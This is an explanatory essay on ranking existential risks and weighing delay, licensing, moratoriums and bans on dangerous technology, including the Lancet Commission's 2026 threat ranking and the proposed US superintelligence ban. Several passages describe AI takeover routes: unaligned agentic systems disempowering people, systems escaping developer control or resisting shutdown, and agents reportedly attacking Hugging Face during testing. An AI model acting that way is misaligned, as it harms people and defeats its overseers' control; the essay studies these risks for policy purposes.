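In practice, ignorance is probably a bigger obstacle. Nobody can measure a change in risk of a millionth of a percentage point, and often nobody can tell whether an action raises the risk or lowers it. If an increase and an equally large decrease are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero however many lives are at stake. Bostrom writes that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its effect on existential risk, "positive or negative", than through the lives saved, but he does not say which effect to expect. His argument is therefore most useful when the direction is clear, as it is for preventing a nuclear war.

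### People alive now, and whose ideal future

The last row of the table shows another difficulty, because B beats A there by 250,000 to one. B would still come first even if spending on it became 100,000 times less effective, so the possible deaths of 100 million living people would hardly ever affect the decision.

Cremer and Kemp (2021) object in *Democratising Risk* that this way of thinking gives no principled guidance on when to put living people first. They call it the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to belief in transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise total well-being, whoever has it. Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, the best choice is the one with the best effects on the far future.

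They doubt that many people hold all three. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that judge actions by their results, and only some of these philosophers would be total utilitarians. Of the 760 members of a transhumanist association who answered a 2007 survey, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties.

Cremer and Kemp's best example is a humanity that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years but makes no major technological progress. By Bostrom's definition, this stagnation is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this wrong. Their reading of Bostrom is accurate, since he describes stagnation and extinction as "of comparable seriousness".

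Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can be true, but they argue that researchers who are unsure which moral theory is right should not rely on a single unusual one, especially when their advice could affect everybody. This objection is strong against ranking stagnation alongside nuclear war, but weaker against giving priority to extinction. Cremer and Kemp agree that other moral views give reasons to care about extinction, such as obligations to our descendants, but deny that these reasons show that the far future should outweigh the present.

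Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to work in the field and became one of its harshest critics, asks a more basic question in the 2023 book *Human Extinction*, which is what would make extinction bad. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On some views, extinction is bad only if the process is bad, for example because billions of people suffer and die. On others, the absence of future people is a further loss. If everybody freely decided to have no children and the last generation lived happily, nothing would be wrong on the first set of views, but Bostrom would count it as an enormous loss.

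Torres has also warned that people who believe an almost infinitely valuable future is at stake could use that belief to excuse terrible acts. Many people in history have killed for the sake of a promised utopia. Defenders reply that an important goal does not justify every means of reaching it, and *The Precipice* tells readers not to be fanatical, act without integrity, or take irreversible steps alone. This answer is sensible, but it adds a moral limit that the expected-value calculation does not contain. A person who accepted only the calculation would have no reason to respect that limit if breaking it seemed likely to reduce the risk.

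Another defence needs no claims about future people. At the tournament experts' estimate of 3%, the expected number of deaths from AI among people now alive is 246 million, far more than from A. Someone who cares only about the living can therefore rank extinction high if it is probable enough. Ideals about the distant future matter most when the probability is low, as with B, or when the outcome kills nobody.

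Cremer and Kemp suggest separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of how bad they would be, so that these disputes don't distort the science. They would also use surveys and public deliberation to find out what people want from the future. Researchers could then report the expected deaths from each hazard alongside the chance that humanity never recovers, and leave readers to weigh the two. The separation would never be complete, because someone still has to decide what to measure.

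### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Charitable donors and researchers in the effective altruism movement often use three criteria to judge where the next dollar will do the most good, which neither expected deaths nor maxipok shows. Scale is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little other people are already doing about it.

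Owen Cotton-Barratt showed how to express these as a product:

good per extra dollar = (good ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in spending) × (percentage increase in spending ÷ extra dollar).

The factors measure scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The middle terms cancel, which leaves the good done by each extra dollar.

For example, suppose that solving a large health problem would save a billion lives and that the world spends $100 billion on it. Solving a smaller problem would save 50 million lives, and the world spends $10 million on it. In both cases, each 10% increase in spending solves 1% of the problem. An extra $1 million raises spending on the large problem by 0.001%, which solves 0.0001% of it and saves 1,000 lives. The same amount raises spending on the smaller problem by 10%, which solves 1% of it and saves 500,000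 lives. The money is much better spent on the smaller problem, although that problem has only a twentieth of the scale.

All three factors are necessary. For example, nobody is working to prevent nearby stars from exploding, but nobody could, so tractability is zero and the product of the three factors is also zero. Neglect is a reason to look at a problem more closely, but it can also be a sign that others have looked and found nothing useful to do.

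Mirror bacteria probably rank high on these criteria. Nobody seems to be trying to make them, so a little funding for research and international agreements might prevent much of the risk, though the size of that risk is very uncertain.

These rankings go out of date as funding grows. According to Cremer and Kemp, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risks by December 2021. Since then, governments have founded AI safety institutes and AI companies have hired safety researchers, so AI risk is less neglected than it was. The best projects also tend to be funded first, so a donor with enough money should move on to the second-ranked risk once the best opportunities in the first have been funded.

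Tractability is usually the least reliable of the three numbers. Researchers can count how much people spend on AI safety, and they can at least ask forecasters about the size of the risk. But nobody knows how much of the risk another $1 million would remove, and the money could even increase it, because safety research might also make AI more capable.

### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published a ranking that includes AI and nuclear war alongside obesity and poor schooling. Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, chaired the commission.

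The Commission counted something as a threat if it was among the largest causes of future health loss that policy could change. It measured each threat in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of a person's health counts as two.

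For each threat, the Commission estimated the total loss between 2025 and 2100 in a plausible best scenario and a plausible worst one. The avoidable burden is the difference between the two. If a disease would cause 12 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) in the worst scenario and 4 billion in the best, its avoidable burden would be 8 billion. The remaining 4 billion would not affect its rank, because policy could not prevent them.

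Seventeen threats passed a threshold of 1 billion DALYs, about twice the loss from Covid-19. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that obesity, including poor diet and lack of exercise, had the largest burden, followed by low educational attainment and income inequality. The estimate for climate change comes from *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026), and the estimates for AI and nuclear war come from *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

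| Threat | Avoidable burden, 2025–2100 | How the Commission classed it |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion DALYs | Major catastrophic threat |
| Malicious AI | About 10.4 billion | Extinction potential |
| Nuclear war and famine | About 9.35 billion | Extinction potential |
| Climate change | About 1.89 billion | Major catastrophic threat |
| Mirror life | No estimate | Left out |

The Commission presented the results as a pyramid. Malicious AI and nuclear war are at the top because they have "extinction potential" before 2100, although the Commission considers extinction unlikely. Below them are 15 major catastrophic threats, including obesity, and then a wider range of diseases and risks. Obesity comes first by avoidable burden but ranks below AI and nuclear war in the pyramid, so quoting only one of these rankings would be misleading.

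A rough calculation shows why extinction does not outweigh every other risk in expected DALYs. If people alive today have an average of 40 healthy years left, killing all 8.2 billion would cause about 328 billion DALYs. At a probability of 3%, the expected loss is 9.8 billion, less than half the burden of obesity. The probability of AI killing everyone would have to be about 7% for the expected loss to match that of obesity.

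DALYs also leave out most of what concerned Parfit, because a person who never exists cannot lose healthy years. Dockrill explains that education ranks higher partly because it slows population growth, which reduces the future burden of disease. In Bostrom's calculation, however, fewer good lives would normally mean a loss. Taken literally, a measure of ill health would improve if humanity went extinct, so the Commission had good reason to classify extinction separately.

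### Where the Commission's AI figures come from

*Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Commission took its extinction probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, rounding the superforecasters' estimate for AI to 0.4% and giving the experts' as 3%. The Commission's figures are therefore not independent confirmation of the tournament's, and its authority in medicine adds little to the evidence about AI extinction. Cribb gives a collective estimate of 10%, which matches neither the superforecasters' estimate nor the experts'.

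The choice between the two groups makes a large difference. Again roughly assuming 40 healthy years per person, a 0.4% chance of extinction comes to 1.3 billion DALYs, only just above the Commission's threshold. The burdens of AI and nuclear war differ by about 11%, far less than this uncertainty, so the difference is a poor reason to call AI the more dangerous.

The Commission's estimates for nuclear war also average over very different futures. 凤凰网 gives a figure of 133 million deaths, but Cribb reports that the possibilities ranged from no war at all to a famine that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The Commission counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. It concluded that AI and nuclear war both have a low probability and immense consequences, but called this conclusion "tenuous".

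"Malicious AI" is a misleading name for what the Commission considered. Cribb, who quotes the Commission's report directly, lists several routes besides biological weapons, which 凤凰网 reports as the only way the Commission thought AI could destroy humanity. People might use AI to bring down governments or destroy financial systems, and false information from AI might spread through medicine, politics and food supply. The last route is "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence", in which systems adopt subgoals that lead them to disempower or eliminate people.

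That is a control failure, and it can happen without a malicious user. The tournament's AI question covered extinction however AI caused it, so the 0.4% and 3% are not estimates of misuse alone. The distinction matters for policy because a government that worried only about malicious users might screen customers and punish criminals, and neither would stop a system that escaped its developer's control.

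The ranking also depends on how risks are grouped. Ord listed engineered pandemics and AI separately, whereas the Commission counted AI-designed pathogens under AI and listed natural pandemics separately. Moving those pathogens into their own category would lower the figure for AI without reducing the overall risk. Cremer and Kemp had already criticised the field for using arbitrary categories.

### Why mirror life was left out

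The Commission considered some dangers that could in theory cause extinction but did not rank them. It judged asteroids and supervolcanoes too unlikely to matter before 2100. It omitted mirror life because nobody has made it and the Commission thought it was too early to quantify the danger. Murray gave a similar explanation in the CSIS podcast episode *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*.

An estimate in DALYs for mirror bacteria would have been little more than a guess, but the same is partly true of AI. A system able to escape all human control does not exist either, and the Commission could include it because forecasters in the tournament had already estimated the risk. The tournament took place two years before biologists published their warning about mirror bacteria, so there was no similar estimate to use.

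Leaving out a danger because it is hard to quantify has the same effect as estimating its probability at zero, at least for a reader who uses the list to divide a budget. This is a serious mistake with mirror life, which is easiest to prevent before anyone knows how to make the organism. The Commission could have listed mirror life without a number. It proposes a permanent body to track global threats to health and, according to CSIS, wants to review the list every year, so mirror life may be added later.

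The Commission also warns against adding the burdens together, because it calculated each one separately and the same person may suffer from obesity, poverty and high blood pressure. If 100 people would each lose ten healthy years to a disease that either better diets or better schooling could prevent, the same 1,000 DALYs count toward both poor diet and poor schooling. Once a government had improved diets, better schooling would prevent fewer DALYs, so the government might want to rank the threats again.

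### Ranking with words instead of numbers

In an assessment for the US government, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, instead compared catastrophic risks largely by qualitative judgement. The hazards included AI, asteroid and comet impacts, and nuclear war. RAND assigned seven researchers to themes that cut across the hazards, more than it assigned to any of those three.

Qualitative judgement has advantages here. A table that gave both asteroid and AI risks to two decimal places would make the evidence for them look equally good, even though researchers can count asteroids and have no such record for AI. Experts can also include a hazard before anybody has estimated its probability, which would have solved the Commission's problem with mirror life. They can say the evidence for a hazard is poor without having to express that as a wider range of estimated deaths.

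Two hazards might both be called "unlikely but catastrophic" even if one has a probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. If they would kill the same number of people, the first has a thousand times as many expected deaths, and a government that spent equally on both would probably be wasting money.

Agreeing in advance on what words for probability mean can help. American intelligence agencies use "unlikely" for a chance of 20 to 45%. Their lowest term, "almost no chance", covers 1 to 5%, which includes the experts' 3% for extinction from AI. The scale has no term for the superforecasters' 0.38% or the 0.1% chance of risk B.

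## Is it safer to delay, redesign or give up a dangerous technology?

A government could delay a dangerous technology, require a safer design, or ban it permanently. Any of these could lead to more deaths if the technology would have cured diseases or prevented some other catastrophe. Deciding what to do therefore requires knowing more than how likely and how bad a disaster caused by the technology would be.

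### The great downside dilemma

In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) uses the term "great downside dilemma" for the choice humanity faces when a technology would greatly improve life if it worked but could end civilisation if it failed. He compares it to being offered a million dollars to play Russian roulette. Few people would accept, but someone who was poor and seriously ill might, because they would have less to lose and the money could pay for treatment.

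His first precedent is the atomic bomb test of July 1945, which some feared had a small chance of igniting the atmosphere. Germany had already surrendered, so the United States was no longer racing Hitler. It went ahead because it hoped to defeat Japan without a long and bloody invasion.

His second precedent was a message that astronomers sent in peacetime, in 1974, from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico towards a group of stars 25,000 light years away. If anyone lives there, they might share their knowledge with us or attack us. The bomb test showed at once that the atmosphere would not ignite, but a reply to the Arecibo message could not arrive for about 50,000 years. Other groups have since sent messages to closer stars, and nobody knows whether this is safe.

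Baum thinks the right choice depends on how bad life would be without the technology. Under severe global warming, heat and humidity across much of the world's land could sometimes exceed what the human body can survive. Spraying sulphate particles to cool the planet would then look attractive. But a war could stop the spraying and cause sudden warming. Baum cites an estimate that nuclear war has a 0.1% to 1% chance of happening each year, which puts the chance of at least one over 500 years between 39% and 99%. If civilisation could survive ordinary warming but not this sudden warming, he thinks it should put up with the ordinary warming, however painful. In 2014 he thought nobody knew enough to decide.

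Baum applies the same reasoning to AI. If an AI system had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but humanity had a 60% chance of dying out without it, launching the system might be the safer choice. He infers that reducing poverty and other dangers could also reduce the risk from AI, because people in less desperate circumstances have less reason to launch a risky system. This is plausible for a government in a crisis, but less so for companies competing for customers.

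### Giving up the technology

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that some technologies were too dangerous to develop. His article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", discussed genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous work and even the pursuit of certain knowledge. The American decision to abandon biological weapons encouraged him.

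Giving up a dangerous technology works only if everyone able to build it does so and others can check that they have. The international treaty against biological weapons had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme after joining.

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it is probably impossible to stop people developing a technology with large commercial potential. A ban on self-copying machines would also have to be watertight, because one breach could be fatal. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a little illegal production does little harm. If a country refused to control self-copying machines, Bostrom thought other countries should try persuasion, then pressure, and finally force, even if that country had not attacked anyone. Enforcing the ban might therefore require a preventive war, which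 could itself cause a global catastrophe if the target had nuclear weapons.

AI raises a further problem because it runs on the computers people use for almost everything else. Baum asks whether humanity would sacrifice much of its computing technology to avoid a disaster. A narrower ban could target the large data centres the most advanced systems now need. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Large data centres are easy to find, but a ban on them would become less effective if developers learned to build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

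Giving up a technology is easiest when few people want it, as with the mirror bacteria that biologists have asked one another not to make. Giving up too much technology could itself be a disaster. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes permanent stagnation, and a society without advanced technology would remain exposed to asteroids and other natural hazards.

### Changing the order of inventions

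Bostrom's alternative was differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. This does not require anyone to stop a technology forever. For example, governments could fund vaccines, sensors and protective equipment while trying to delay new biological weapons. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because he thought superintelligence could help people design defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

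In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues refined the idea by describing three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. Safety technologies, such as a method that keeps AI systems from resisting shutdown, make the dangerous technology itself less harmful. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, limit the damage. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

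Substitutes have an advantage over bans because they give people a reason to abandon the dangerous technology voluntarily. One of Baum's examples is nuclear fusion. If it became cheap, countries could burn less fossil fuel and would have less reason to cool the planet with sulphates. But scientists have worked on fusion for decades, and Baum did not know whether it would ever be affordable.

Differential development depends on predicting which technologies will be protective, which can be hard. Even a real safety improvement could increase the danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish developers who value their own survival can be expected to accept larger risks than would be good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a developer would refuse to launch a system with a 40% chance of killing everyone but would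 launch one with a 20% chance. A technique that halved the first system's risk would then raise the actual danger from zero to 20%.

### Redesign, licences and moratoriums

A safer design can preserve most of a technology's benefits. A molecular factory fixed to a bench, for example, could make useful products with no chance of getting out of control. But this approach works only if engineers know what might go wrong and every builder uses the safe design. It doesn't protect against somebody who wants to cause harm. AI developers also can't reliably check whether a system has the goals they intended.

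Licensing can make safer design compulsory. A regulator examines each product before anyone may sell it, as with medicines. The regulator needs tests that reveal the danger and staff who understand the results. It also needs to act early enough. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a licence that covered only public release would not have prevented the attack.

A moratorium stops work temporarily. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year, scientists met at Asilomar in California, agreed on precautions for containing the organisms, and recommended that most of the work resume. They had a clear task to complete during the pause, and few laboratories could do the experiments. A moratorium achieves much less if nobody uses the time to make the technology safer. If it has no clear condition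 for ending, it may become a permanent ban without proper debate.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Delay has a cost if the technology would reduce other existential risks. Let p(t) be the chance that the technology causes a catastrophe if people wait t years before using it, and let b be the yearly risk from other causes that it would remove. For small risks, the total is roughly

total risk = p(t) + b × t.

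Suppose waiting would cut the technology's own risk from 5% to 4%, and the technology would remove 0.1% a year of other risk. The break-even delay is

(5% − 4%) ÷ 0.1% per year = 10 years.

| Wait needed to reach 4% | Risk from the technology | Other risk during the wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 5 years | 4% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 years | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| 20 years | 4% | 2% | 6% |

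If safety improves gradually, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the technology's risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. If researchers could remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, they would remove 0.5 points in the first year, and delay would remain worthwhile for around 15 years, until the risk had fallen to about 1%. If they could remove only a hundredth each year, they would remove 0.05 points in the first year, and waiting would raise the total risk.

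The answer therefore depends on how quickly people can make the technology safer, which nobody knows for AI, and on how much other risk the technology would remove. If it would remove only 0.05% a year, the break-even delay for reducing the technology's own risk from 5% to 4% would be 20 years. If it would remove no other risk, waiting would add nothing to the total risk.

### When one group can decide for everyone

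Even if most developers agree to wait, the most optimistic one may go ahead. This problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, gets worse as more groups become able to act alone.

Suppose ten groups could each take a dangerous step, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The step will be taken if even one group makes that mistake. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 40%. With 50 groups, it rises to about 92%, although each group is still 95% likely to judge correctly.

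In 1939, Szilard asked fellow nuclear physicists to keep quiet about experiments suggesting that a chain reaction was possible, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results anyway. Sending messages to extraterrestrials poses the same problem, since anyone with a powerful enough transmitter can do it on behalf of the whole planet.

Real groups' mistakes are correlated because the groups read the same research and often share the same assumptions. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance that someone acted would be 5%, so the true figure should lie between 5% and 40%.

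In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg suggested that people in this position should share their reasoning and be willing to defer to the group. If at least two of the ten groups had to judge the step safe before anyone took it, the chance of a mistake would fall from 40% to about 9%. If six had to agree, it would fall to about 3 in a million.

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. If the step is safe and each group has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 40% chance that at least one will block it. A majority vote avoids both extremes, but only if the losing side obeys it, and companies and countries that profit from going first have a reason to ignore the vote.

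### Lost benefits

The simplest argument against delay is that people would go without the benefits. *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026), a statement from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a much more radical version of this argument. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will eventually do so. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

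He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

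When Bostrom allows for progress in safety, he finds that some delay is often worthwhile, but usually less than ten years. Longer delays are usually not worthwhile because about 62 million people, or 0.76% of the world's population, die each year. If superintelligence could prevent all these deaths, a delay that cut its risk from 5% to 4% would benefit people now alive only if it lasted less than about 1.3 years, compared with ten years in the earlier calculation. In many cases, Bostrom prefers to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

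This result depends on counting only people who are already alive. Bostrom's earlier work, which also counted future generations, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. In the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that his analysis leaves out factors needed to decide the best timing overall. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

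The 97% limit is flawed even for people who care only about the living, because the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The average would rise from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would accept that trade. Bostrom is right that people will die because of delay, but adding up years of life is a poor way to decide how much risk to impose on people who have not agreed to it.

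### Rivals who continue

A careful developer who waits may simply let a careless one go first. Suppose the careful developer's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe now and would have a 4% chance after a delay, while a rival's system has a 10% chance. If q is the chance that the rival launches first because of the delay, the risk after waiting is

4% × (1 − q) + 10% × q.

This is below 5% only if q is less than 1 in 6. A fairly small chance of losing the race can therefore cancel the benefit of waiting.

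President Donald Trump makes the political version of this argument. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States is well ahead of China. But a large lead would also lower q, which is a reason to think that the country could risk some delay.

Rivals may also be hurrying partly because the leader is. An agreement that both sides could check would let them slow down together, and Ord thinks one between the United States and China is possible, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). The argument about rivals is therefore strong against a long delay by one country alone but much weaker against an enforceable treaty.

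### Can growth buy safety?

Slowing down could also leave humanity in a dangerous period for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that speeding up technology in general may raise the yearly risk at first but lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, partly because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology.

The other reason is that richer societies will pay more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that an extra dollar of consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, and that these people have a more valuable future to protect. Risk could therefore rise as a society develops and then fall, as some kinds of air pollution did in industrial countries. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve.

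*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a version of their formula for the risk at time t:

m(t) = m̃ × C(t)^ε × x(t)^β.

Here C is consumption, x is the share of output that people do not give up for safety, and m̃ is a constant. The exponents ε and β set how strongly risk responds to consumption and to safety. If ε is 1 and β is 3, doubling consumption would double the risk. But if people also went from giving up nothing to giving up a quarter of output, x would fall from 1 to 0.75, and the risk would be 2 × 0.75³, or about 0.84 times its original level, even though consumption had doubled.

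In the 2020 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner calls the dangerous middle stage a "time of perils" and warns that even a short period of stagnation could greatly reduce humanity's prospects. The abstract of a newer version, published in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Stopping all progress is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist, because those technologies, such as nuclear weapons, would remain while work on defences stopped.

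This is a good argument against general stagnation, but it offers little support for speeding up AI, because the 2024 result is about accelerating every sector equally. A society could slow down AI and still grow richer and develop better vaccines, as differential technological development recommends.

The model also assumes that society's willingness to pay for safety becomes policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that a lack of coordination could prevent this. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that wealth might not help, because countries that fear conquest may spend heavily on dangerous weapons however rich they are. The Cold War superpowers were among the richest countries in history, yet they built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Even in Aschenbrenner's own model, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with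 the economy and research becomes much less productive.

Economic models can support putting safety ahead of growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests doing so, other things being equal, because societies tend to care more about safety as they grow richer. It cites the rising share of spending on health as evidence.

### The proposed US ban on superintelligence

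In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a moratorium, licensing and relinquishment. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. According to Roll Call, developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

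The ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent. It would cover systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

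Sanders argues partly that companies will not stop by themselves. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and accuses all three of racing ahead. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

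Critics object that the bill covers too much. It would outlaw any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can automate such research. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about medical uses. But if the sponsors' description of current models is right, the bill would ban the most advanced systems already in use, and it would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. This is a serious drafting flaw, though Congress could fix it without abandoning the pause.

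In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, supports a federal AI agency and thinks a pause lasting several years may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. This distinction is sensible because a pause can end when the technology is safe enough, whereas a permanent ban gives up the benefits even if researchers solve the safety problem. However, a later Congress could repeal the ban, so "permanent" here means only that the law has no end date.

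*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that he would "rather be safe than sorry". Baum's dilemma shows that refusing a technology can also lead to deaths, which the slogan overlooks. The slogan is a better argument for a pause than for refusing the technology, because a pause would do less harm and give researchers time to reduce the risk.

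In the same speech, Sanders called AI a national emergency, but this had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare one. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both houses of Congress. Trump, who opposes international control of AI, could still veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

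A narrower law may have a better chance of passing. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" that would bar recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, until people have more control over the process. He thinks some Republicans might support it. Such a law would still have to distinguish systems that help human researchers from those that replace them, which the present bill does not do.
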